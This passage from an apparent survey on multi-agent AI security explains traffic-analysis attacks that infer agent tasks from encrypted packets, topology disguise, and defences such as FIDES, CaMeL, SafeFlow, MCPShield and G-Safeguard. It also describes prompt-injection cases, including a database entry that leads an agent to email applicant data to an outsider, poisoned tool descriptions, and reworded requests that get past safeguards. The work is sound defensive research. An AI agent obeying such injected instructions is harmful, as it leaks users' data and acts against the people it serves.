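Cheung and colleagues check this by running the same tasks several times with and without the extra links and comparing how similar the final answers are within and between the two groups. This resembles the test that separates active from passive attacks, but it covers only the final answers and allows a small difference. The difference stayed within their limit in all 18 combinations of model, layout and task set.

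Illusion lowered the link-inference F1 score of the attack by Wu, Lin and colleagues from over 0.87 to 0.62. When GPT-5.4 inferred the links by reading the messages, the score fell from over 0.62 to below 0.38. The false links remained effective even when attackers first tried to remove suspicious messages. Cheung and colleagues did not test WebWeaver, and they could not compare Illusion with MIRAGE because MIRAGE's code was not public.

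An attacker with an F1 score of 0.62 can still have a useful map of the system, because Illusion adds false links without removing real ones. If a system has as many false links as real ones, an attacker who finds all of them has a precision of 50 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Someone who wants to copy the design would have to work out which links matter, but someone looking for a route to a particular agent could try several.

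The extra messages may also spread private data, because they draw on the sender's real output to be convincing. In the laptop purchase, a false link from the buyer to the researcher could carry Northfield's quotation into the researcher's context, and then into a search query. Illusion's checks cover the system's answers and accuracy, so they would not reveal that the search operator had learned the price.

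## Inferring the task from encrypted traffic

An outsider who cannot read the agents' messages or place an agent among them may still be able to record their encrypted traffic. Computers send data over a network in packets, and anyone along the route, such as an internet provider or the operator of an office's Wi-Fi, can log them. Logging the packets does not affect the agents, so the attack is passive. The attacker then tries to infer the agents' task from the log.

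### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides a packet's contents but not its size, its direction or the time at which it passes. As McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, explain, modern TLS preserves sizes almost exactly:

size of the encrypted data = size of the original data + C

Here C is a small constant. Sizes are informative because most language-model services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. If a packet holds one token, its size reveals the token's length. "Certainly" takes six more bytes than "yes", and encryption does not hide the difference. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an earlier attack reconstructed 27 per cent of a model's responses from encrypted traffic and inferred the topic of 53 per cent.

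Agents add pauses and repetition to this pattern. Suppose the laptop company's agents use a model in the cloud. To start a search, the researcher's program sends its context to the model, which an observer sees as a burst, an unbroken series of packets in one direction. The model replies with a short tool call, which appears as a small burst in the other direction. The connection to the model is then idle while the search server works. When the results arrive, the program sends the context again with ten search results added, so this burst is larger. A task with many searches would repeat this cycle with larger requests each time, while a debate between agents would consist mainly of long replies with few pauses.

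In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded such patterns in the traffic between users and agents. An agent that drew diagrams first wrote a description of the layout, then called a slow outside service, which left the connection idle for a long time. An agent that searched the literature got a quick response from its tool, then wrote a long summary. Image generation began with text, paused, and ended with a large burst of data.

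### Ten tasks in two layouts

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether such patterns reveal the task of a whole team of agents. The observer records the packets between the agents and their model, but not the messages between agents.

Teams of two to five agents worked on 150 tasks, 15 in each of ten categories: bargaining, research, programming, databases, bug fixing, reported software problems, long reports, clinical questions, contract analysis and debate. Each team used either a star layout with a planner at the center or a fully connected layout, which the paper calls a graph. Because a model's answers vary, the researchers repeated each task up to 15 times.

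For each run, a program calculated 247 features from the packets' times, sizes and directions, such as the typical size of a burst and the length of the pauses. A random forest, which consists of many decision trees, then predicted the task's category. Each tree assigns the run to a category through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and the forest's output is the most common result. The researchers kept all runs of each task together when they split the data, so the forest was tested on tasks that were not in its training data.

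The table gives the balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of runs recognised in each category, averaged over the ten categories. Random guessing would score 10%.

| What the observer uses | Fully connected | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All features, all agents | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| No packet sizes or data volumes | 54.0 | 58.7 |
| Traffic of one agent | 66.5 | 78.0 |
| Traffic of up to four agents | 84.3 | 85.9 |

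If all ten categories are equally likely at the start, the best of these results is a gain of 76 percentage points by the formula for passive attacks. In the star topology, observing one agent's traffic is enough to achieve most of that gain. However, in a team of two, one agent can account for half the traffic, and Pouryousef and colleagues do not report the results by team size.

The attack works less well when the layout differs from the one used in training. A forest trained on one layout scored 52 per cent on runs in the other, compared with 83 per cent when the layout stayed the same. An attacker who already knows the communication topology can collect training data from a matching layout.

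Most of the leading features in the fully connected layout describe what the agents send to the model. The most important feature in both layouts was the size of large outgoing bursts, which depends on how much text the agents put into their requests. In a separate test on single users, Pouryousef and colleagues treated request length as a misleading shortcut. Request packets alone were enough to identify which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent in 51.7 per cent of cases, against 16.7 per cent by chance, so the main test excluded request packets.

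The multi-agent test included sizes, although its task categories come from different datasets. The clinical questions come from MedQA and the contracts from LegalBench, and each dataset probably has its own typical length and format. Some of the 86 per cent may therefore reflect the task's source rather than how the agents worked on it. The results without sizes avoid most of this problem and are still more than five times the chance level.

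### Two totals and two accuracies

The paper's abstract and introduction both report 2,838 multi-agent runs and an accuracy of up to 90.7 per cent on multi-agent tasks. But the methods section reports 4,070 successful runs, of which 3,970 had usable recordings and were kept. The highest accuracy in the results is 86.0 per cent.

Pouryousef and colleagues explain neither difference. The abstract also gives higher figures for single users than the results do, with 97.7 against 95.7 per cent for identifying the model and 76.7 against 67.4 per cent for identifying the kind of prompt. Perhaps the abstract and introduction describe an earlier round of experiments. Until the researchers explain the differences, 86 per cent is the safer figure, because the paper shows which features and test produced it.

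### From the benchmark to a real network

The observer needs no access to the links between agents. Running its three agents inside one program would not be enough to protect the laptop company, because their requests to a cloud model still cross the internet. The benchmark does not cover an observer who sees only the link to a tool or only the link to a supplier's agent.

The model behind its multi-agent traffic ran on the researchers' own server, and they recorded the packets on the server's loopback interface, which carries data between programs on one machine. This traffic therefore did not cross the internet either. On an internet route, varying delays would blur the pauses, and network equipment usually limits packets to a smaller size than a loopback interface does.

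All the agents used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024. Using one model throughout isolates the effect of the task, but a company may use several models or a provider may replace one. The tests on single users showed that an observer can tell models apart by their traffic. Changing only the layout lowered the forest's score by 31 percentage points, so a forest that learned to recognise tasks from one model's traffic could also do much worse with another's.

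The set of tasks was also closed, so every run belonged to one of the ten categories. On a real network, the forest would assign a run outside those categories, such as payroll, to one of them. False alarms can also outnumber correct ones when a task is rare. Suppose one run in 100 is a contract analysis, and the forest recognises 86 per cent of each category and spreads its errors evenly over the other nine. Among 10,000 runs, it would correctly flag 86 of the 100 contract analyses and wrongly flag about 154 other runs, so only 36 per cent of its alarms would be right.

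Finally, Pouryousef and colleagues assume that the attacker can separate each run's traffic from the rest. They cut their recordings at the start and end times their own software logged. An outsider has no such log. If the company's agents bought laptops and wrote a report at the same time, the attacker would first have to work out which packets belonged to which task.

An observer who infers the task correctly still learns only its general type. They might learn that the company's agents were bargaining, but not over what or up to what price.

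### AgentPrint

Zhang and colleagues instead watched the connection between a person's browser and an agent in the cloud. Their attack, AgentPrint, identifies which agent the person is using. They tested it on 50 of the most popular GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users can build and share. Unlike the multi-agent benchmark, this test used a commercial service over the internet.

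The researchers wrote 150 prompts for each agent to trigger its special functions, and kept 7,311 traffic recordings. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 time windows and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction during each window. A neural network then identifies the agent from these counts.

AgentPrint achieved an F1 score of 0.866 when it used all of the browser's traffic, including traffic from pages that the agent had linked to, and 0.824 when it used only traffic to and from the agent service. Zhang and colleagues then added 428 recordings from 166 other agents, which the attack had to recognise as unfamiliar, and the scores fell only to 0.848 and 0.812. But this was a small sample, since more than 750,000 GPTs existed in October 2024. The researchers also excluded agents without special functions and discarded short exchanges of plain text, both of which leave less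 of a pattern in the traffic.

AgentPrint can also sort traffic into five kinds of behaviour, such as making an image or calling an outside service. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.924 for this in the main text and 0.889 in the appendix, and does not explain the difference. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites AgentPrint and the multi-agent benchmark for a defensive purpose, as a company might look for similar patterns to find agents that its staff use without permission.

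The second part of AgentPrint infers a user's occupation from the agents they use over time. A doctor, for instance, may often consult a medical agent. Zhang and colleagues compared the agents' functions with the work activities in O\*NET, a US government database of 923 occupations, and ranked broad occupational groups by how well they matched. They counted an inference as correct if the right group ranked in the top three.

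| Users | Number | Right group in first three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, from occupations that language models can assist most | 3,306 | 73.9 |
| Simulated, from all occupations | 5,538 | 58.9 |
| Survey participants | 49 | 69.1 |

Language models generated a description of a working day for each simulated user and selected five agents for it. The survey participants ranked the five agents they would be most likely to use. For both groups, the researchers then simulated the mistakes AgentPrint would make in identifying those agents, rather than testing it on the users' own traffic.

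The occupational groups also differ greatly in size. Managers, technologists, and clerical and service workers made up 33 of the 49 participants, so an attacker who always named these three groups would have been right 67 per cent of the time. Always naming the three largest groups in the first set of simulated users would be right 52 per cent of the time. AgentPrint does not use these proportions, and an attacker might not know them. Still, the survey is weak evidence that agent use reveals much more than which occupations are common.

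### Single chats

Whisper Leak, the attack by McDonald and Bar Or, shows that the encrypted answer to a single chatbot question can reveal the question's topic. They sent 28 models 100 wordings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then tested whether a classifier could identify the money-laundering questions from the encrypted answers.

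They measured its success by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the average precision as the attacker moves from flagging only the clearest cases to flagging all of them. A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent, and guessing would score about 50 per cent here. The AUPRC was above 98 per cent for 17 of the 28 models.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimate that, for 17 models, if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an attacker could find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations without any false alarms. The data cannot establish this. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as one in 3,900, which would produce two or three false alarms for every conversation about the topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading the estimate cautiously.

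### Padding, batching and delay

A service can disguise its traffic by padding packets with meaningless data so that their sizes reveal less. It can batch tokens, holding them back and sending several together, which hides their individual lengths and the gaps between them. It can also insert fake packets or delay real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested three of these defences with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | AUPRC without (%) | AUPRC with (%) | Cost |
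|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5 | 92.9 | More data per token (amount not measured) |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2 | 94.8 | Text arrives later and in larger pieces (delay not measured) |
| Fake packets | 98.1 | 93.3 | Two to three times the traffic |

The researchers chose this model for the comparison because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect. The defences helped other models more. When the attacker used only packet sizes, fake packets lowered the AUPRC from 90.0 to 72.1 per cent for Grok 3 mini and from 87.8 to 70.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The padding figures come from a live service, but the researchers simulated batching and fake packets on recorded traffic.

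In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, the typical gap between response packets was between 19 and 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. If each packet held one token, the first token in a batch of five would wait 76 to 208 milliseconds for the other four. A person might notice the longer delay as slightly jerky text, but batching would barely delay an agent's program that needs the complete tool call before it can act.

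OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. Other providers declined or did not respond. All the Whisper Leak attack results predate these changes.

None of these studies tested padding or batching on multi-agent traffic. The closest evidence is that the forest that didn't use sizes still did far better than chance, so even perfect padding might not be enough, because it doesn't hide the pauses while tools work. Padding the model's replies, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, also doesn't change the sizes of the agents' requests, which were among the most useful features. The company would have to pad those requests itself.

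Pouryousef and colleagues tested two measures with less overhead, though only against an attacker trying to identify which model a single user has. Rewording the prompts lowered the attacker's accuracy from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent, and changing how randomly the model picks its words lowered it to between 75.0 and 88.8 per cent. The random forest was trained on traffic without these changes, so an attacker who collected new training data might regain some of the lost accuracy.

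Random delays blur the timing, but an attacker can still recover the pattern by averaging over many runs. The strongest protection is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate, using fake packets when there is no real data to send. McDonald and Bar Or describe the overhead in data and delay as high, but do not measure it.

Suppose the link between the researcher and its model carries a 1,500-byte packet every 20 milliseconds in each direction. An observer then sees the same stream whether the researcher is reading prices or doing nothing. The link uses about 6.5 gigabytes a day each way, and a 150-kilobyte context takes two seconds to send. If the company switches the stream off between tasks to save data, the observer can again see when a task begins and how long it lasts.

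## Which defences stop which kind of attack

Most defences against passive attacks have to be in place before the attack starts. A constant stream of packets, for example, protects the laptop company only if it is already running when an observer starts to record. Copying a query leaves no trace in the agents' records, so the company cannot learn of it from them. If it hears of the copying from someone else, it can make some secrets worthless, for instance by cancelling an access key, but the observer will still know that the company would pay $240,000 for 200 laptops.

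An active attack leaves more chances for defence than a passive one. The company can keep a false price out of the system, notice it while the agents are working, or correct the result afterwards. If the buyer asks for a quotation before the planner rules a machine out, the false price only leads to one extra email. If the company notices only after the order, it may still be able to cancel, but it also has to remove the price from the agents' contexts and any shared memory. Some active attacks can't be undone. For example, if a supplier gets the buyer to reveal the ceiling, the company can't take that information back, just as it can't when a supplier reads the ceiling in a query.

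### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets the receiver of a message check who sent it and whether anyone has changed it. The sender keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. The sender's program computes the signature from the message and the private key, and the receiver's program checks the signature against the message and the public key. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed.

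If the company's agents signed their messages, the Agent-in-the-Middle attack would fail, because the attacker could not sign its own text in the researcher's name. An intermediary could still withhold a message or replay a signed order, so each order needs a number or a timestamp that the supplier compares with earlier orders.

Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, combine signatures with other protections. Their October proposal, which comes from the telecommunications company Orange, has four main parts:

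1. Each agent receives a short-lived credential that states what it may do for the present task.
2. Two agents prove their identities to each other before they exchange anything. In ordinary TLS, usually only the server does so.
3. The sender puts its message into a signed envelope, which the receiver can check even if several intermediaries have passed it on.
4. Where necessary, the sender adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the message follows the rules of the task without revealing the private data behind it.

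The signed envelope still protects a message after it passes through a relay, where TLS protection ends. The envelope needs a format that always encodes the same content as the same bytes, because an honest relay that unpacks and repacks a JSON message may change its bytes and break the signature.

None of this shows that a message is true. If the search server signs the false price of $1,240, the signature proves only that the server sent $1,240. Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious result that follows the rules still yields a valid zero-knowledge proof. The signature does let the company show afterwards which server supplied the price.

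A signature also does not restrict what the receiver does with a message. The operator who receives a signed query for "200 laptops under $1,200" can still pass it to the supplier. The signature makes the leak more valuable to the supplier, who can check that the query came from the company's agent.

The proposal contains no measurements, so the argument for it relies on the known properties of the cryptography. Budzyn and colleagues expect zero-knowledge proofs to be slow to produce and envelopes to grow as each agent adds a proof. Signatures that resist quantum computers take 2,420 to 4,627 bytes instead of 64. Agents that run inside one program may need few of these measures.

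### Labels that limit both kinds of attack

Information-flow control labels data by source and sensitivity and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system of this kind from Microsoft called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which is the set R of people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label in both respects. For example,

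(T, R₁) ⊔ (U, R₂) = (U, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here ⊔ means combining the labels, and R₁ ∩ R₂ contains the readers in both sets. The laptop ceiling is trusted and only the company may read it, while a web page is untrusted and anyone may read it. If the planner writes a message based on both, it is untrusted and only the company may read it.

Before each tool call, FIDES can check two rules:

- A call with serious consequences, such as placing an order, must come from trusted data.
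- A call that sends data out may send it only to permitted readers.

FIDES's rule about consequences limits active attacks. If a web page contains an instruction to order from a certain shop, the resulting call is labelled untrusted and FIDES blocks it. The rule about readers limits passive attacks. A query containing the price limit cannot go to the search server, because the server's operator is not a permitted reader. This restriction applies whether or not the operator copies queries.

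The rules would also stop the purchase if applied strictly. Once the planner has read a web page, everything it writes counts as untrusted, so it cannot approve an order. The researcher has the price limit in its context, so every query it writes counts as secret and it cannot search. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the same problem, in which an agent's label quickly becomes too restrictive.

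FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the agent only the variable's name. A separate model without tools can read the text and answer a question about it, and FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list. A choice among three laptops carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, which is too little to contain an instruction. But a false price in the text can still determine which laptop the model picks.

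The company could similarly keep the price limit from the researcher, so that no query could contain or hint at it. The planner would then have to discard the machines that cost too much.

### What FIDES costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, and 36 attacker goals. The table gives the results with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The injection counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly, and the task figures are averages over the four fields.

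| Agent | Successful injections | Tasks completed, no attack (%) | Tasks completed, under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no rules | 152 | 84.3 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary, with rules | 0 | 41.9 | 39.2 |
| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 60.6 | 51.9 |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same rules. However, it completed 34 points fewer than an ordinary agent without rules. Under attack, this gap shrank to 22 points because the injections also disrupted the unprotected agent's work. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's advantage over an ordinary agent under the same rules rose to 16 points.

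No injections succeeded, but this result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every data field that the benchmark's attacks use, whereas a company cannot know in advance which fields an attack will use. They also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantee does not cover poisoned descriptions like those that MCP-ITP generates.

AgentDojo tests injections, so these results do not measure how much a passive reader would learn. The labels track data that agents pass on directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agents' choices. Suppose the buyer haggles only when an offer is above the ceiling. A supplier who receives a second email then knows that its offer was above the ceiling, even though no email mentions the figure. Costa and colleagues also exclude timing and packet length from their model, so FIDES offers no protection against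 traffic analysis.

Labels are hard to track through language models because the models rephrase what they read. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that labels also have to follow data when a model paraphrases it, is influenced by it in a decision or remembers it between sessions. In their 400 scenarios, a tracker built for this was substantially better than FIDES at detecting when data from one source had reached a sensitive action. Such tracking takes time, and *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the delay as a practical obstacle for agents that have to respond quickly.

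### Labels that get lost between agents

Protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed with CaMeL, a defence for single agents. In CaMeL, one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone, and a second model without tools processes untrusted data.

The researchers gave this protection to an orchestrator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends notifications. A user asked for a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The database agent and the orchestrator correctly treated this instruction as data. But the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent the email.

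Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends trusted instructions and untrusted data separately, so the data never reaches the receiving agent's planning model. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0 per cent with multi-CaMeL. Because the last two figures are so close, the demonstration with the job applicants is better evidence of the gap between agents than the benchmark is. Multi-CaMeL also completed fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

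Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without rules on what data a call may contain. Without such rules, Multi-CaMeL would not stop the buyer from using a false email address for Northfield, because an address is data, not an instruction. But the labels would reach the buyer, so the company could add a rule that emails may go only to addresses from a trusted source.

*Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found a similar weakness across the field, concluding that current defences are useful components but combine poorly.

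*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tracks risks across all the agents at once. A model labels requests and actions for risks such as reading a password or sending data outside the system. SafeFlow holds back irreversible actions until it has checked the whole route that led to them. It can therefore stop a password from leaving the system even if one agent reads it, another rewords it and a third tries to send it.

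On four benchmarks of harmful requests and prompt injection, SafeFlow lowered the average attack success rate from 69.3 to 12.7 per cent. The share of harmless tasks completed fell from 95.0 to 90.6 per cent, a much smaller loss than with FIDES. But the protection is weaker, because the model that assigns labels can make mistakes. When Dai and colleagues reworded the harmful requests using known methods for getting past safeguards, the attack success rate rose to between 19.1 and 32.3 per cent.

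### Vetting tools with MCPShield

A company can also check a tool before its agents rely on it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MCPShield*, described a system in February that does this in three stages:

1. Before use, the agent calls the server's tools with invented arguments, and a model judges whether the results fit the tools' descriptions.
2. During use, the server runs in a restricted environment that records which files and network addresses it tries to reach.
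3. After a number of calls, a model compares the server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

The researchers tested 76 malicious servers with agents based on six models. On average, the attack failed in 10.05 per cent of cases without MCPShield and in 95.30 per cent with it. The later stages matter most for servers that change after approval, as Deadbugz did. The initial test caught only 2 to 55 per cent of these, depending on the model, but all three stages together stopped 79 to 98 per cent.

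Zhou and colleagues state that MCPShield avoids false alarms on harmless servers, but their results support this only for some models. Agents wrongly rejected 2.4 per cent of harmless servers with GPT-4o-mini, 18.8 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 29.4 per cent with Qwen3-235B. The average across the six models was 11.6 per cent. At that rate, if one server in 100 were malicious, only about one in 13 rejected servers would be malicious. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/17, which suggests that the test used only about 17 harmless servers.

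These experiments cover servers that run on the user's own machine, where MCPShield can watch them. It might still have missed postmark-mcp, because the hidden recipient was part of the normal request to Postmark and a record of network addresses would have shown nothing unusual. With a remote server such as the company's search tool, the operator can answer test and real queries correctly while keeping a copy of each.

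### Finding compromised agents in the message graph

Some defences look for compromised agents instead of hostile tools. After each round of messages, *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts each agent's text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A graph neural network combines each agent's vector with those of the agents it exchanges messages with and estimates the probability that the agent is compromised. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of suspicious agents.

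*INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a refinement that separates attackers from infected agents, meaning honest agents that have accepted an attacker's claims. An infected agent must have a neighbour that is an attacker or is itself infected, and INFA-Guard uses this to correct its first estimates. It replaces suspected attackers with copies of honest agents and has a model edit the infected agents' replies.

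The INFA-Guard paper compares both systems on randomly linked agents that use GPT-4o-mini. The table gives the percentage of agents that behaved maliciously or answered wrongly after three rounds.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims, common-sense questions | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| False claims, general knowledge | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| False claims, school mathematics | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
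| Tool attack | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |

The advantage does not hold in every test. With Qwen3-235B, a rival called AgentSafe limited tool attacks to 0.3 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for INFA-Guard, although the INFA-Guard paper claims the lowest rate in every scenario. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard with Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks affected more agents with the defence than without it in all four layouts. In the star layout, for example, the rate rose from 16.7 to 25.0 per cent. Their paper nevertheless reports that G-Safeguard, which they trained on messages from GPT-4o-mini, works with other models.

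Neither defence can act until the agents have exchanged messages, so some agents may already have accepted a false claim. The repairs also work less well when agents do different jobs. If G-Safeguard cut the researcher's link to the planner, the planner would receive no prices. If INFA-Guard replaced the researcher with a copy of the buyer, the copy would have an email tool but no search engine. Agents can replace each other more easily when they all discuss the same question, as they do in most of these tests.

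A tool that only copies data gives these detectors nothing to find. Whatever method a detector uses, its alarm depends on the record *t* of what the agents sent, received and did. Copying leaves the probability of every record unchanged, so

P(alarm | copying) = Σ P(alarm | t) × P(t | copying) = Σ P(alarm | t) × P(t | no copying) = P(alarm | no copying)

If a detector raises an alarm in 5 per cent of honest runs, it also raises one in 5 per cent of runs with copying, so an alarm does not help tell the two apart. More training data would not change this. The company needs evidence from outside the agents' records, such as the email logs that could reveal postmark-mcp.

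### The defences compared

Among the other defences, approved lists and hardware enclaves protect against a dishonest router, filters remove values a recipient should not see, false links disguise the communication topology, and padding disguises traffic. In the table, "measured" means researchers tested the effect, and "argued" means the effect follows from how the defence works.

| Defence | Active attack | Passive reading | Traffic analysis |
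|---|---|---|---|
| Signed messages and calls | Exposes altered and forged messages, but not false results (argued) | No protection from the receiver (argued) | None (argued) |
| FIDES | No successful injections in AgentDojo (measured) | Keeps labelled secrets from unauthorised readers (argued) | None (argued) |
| multi-CaMeL | Attack success down from 12.9 to 0.0% (measured) | Only with added rules on data (argued) | None (argued) |
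| SafeFlow | Attack success down from 69.3 to 12.7% (measured) | Stops labelled secrets from leaving (argued) | None (argued) |
| MCPShield | Attacks stopped up from 10.05 to 95.30% (measured) | May reveal copying by local tools, but not by remote ones (argued) | None (argued) |
| G-Safeguard | Agents affected by tool attacks down from 67.5 to 13.1% (measured) | None (argued) | None (argued) |
| INFA-Guard | Agents affected by tool attacks down from 67.5 to 2.1% (measured) | None (argued) | None (argued) |
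| Approved list of websites and packages | Blocks 31 to 100% of a router's altered calls, depending on the test (measured) | None (argued) | None (argued) |
| Router in a hardware enclave | Blocks rewriting by the router (measured) | Blocks reading by the router (measured) | None (argued) |
| Filtering by recipient (RECONS) | Limits what an attacker can extract (argued) | Stops about 70% of forbidden values (measured) | None (argued) |
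| False links (Illusion) | Makes it harder to choose a target (argued) | Link-inference F1 down from over 0.62 to below 0.38 (measured) | Extra messages may blur the pattern (argued) |
| Random padding | None (argued) | None (argued) | AUPRC down from 97.5 to 92.9% for single chats (measured) |
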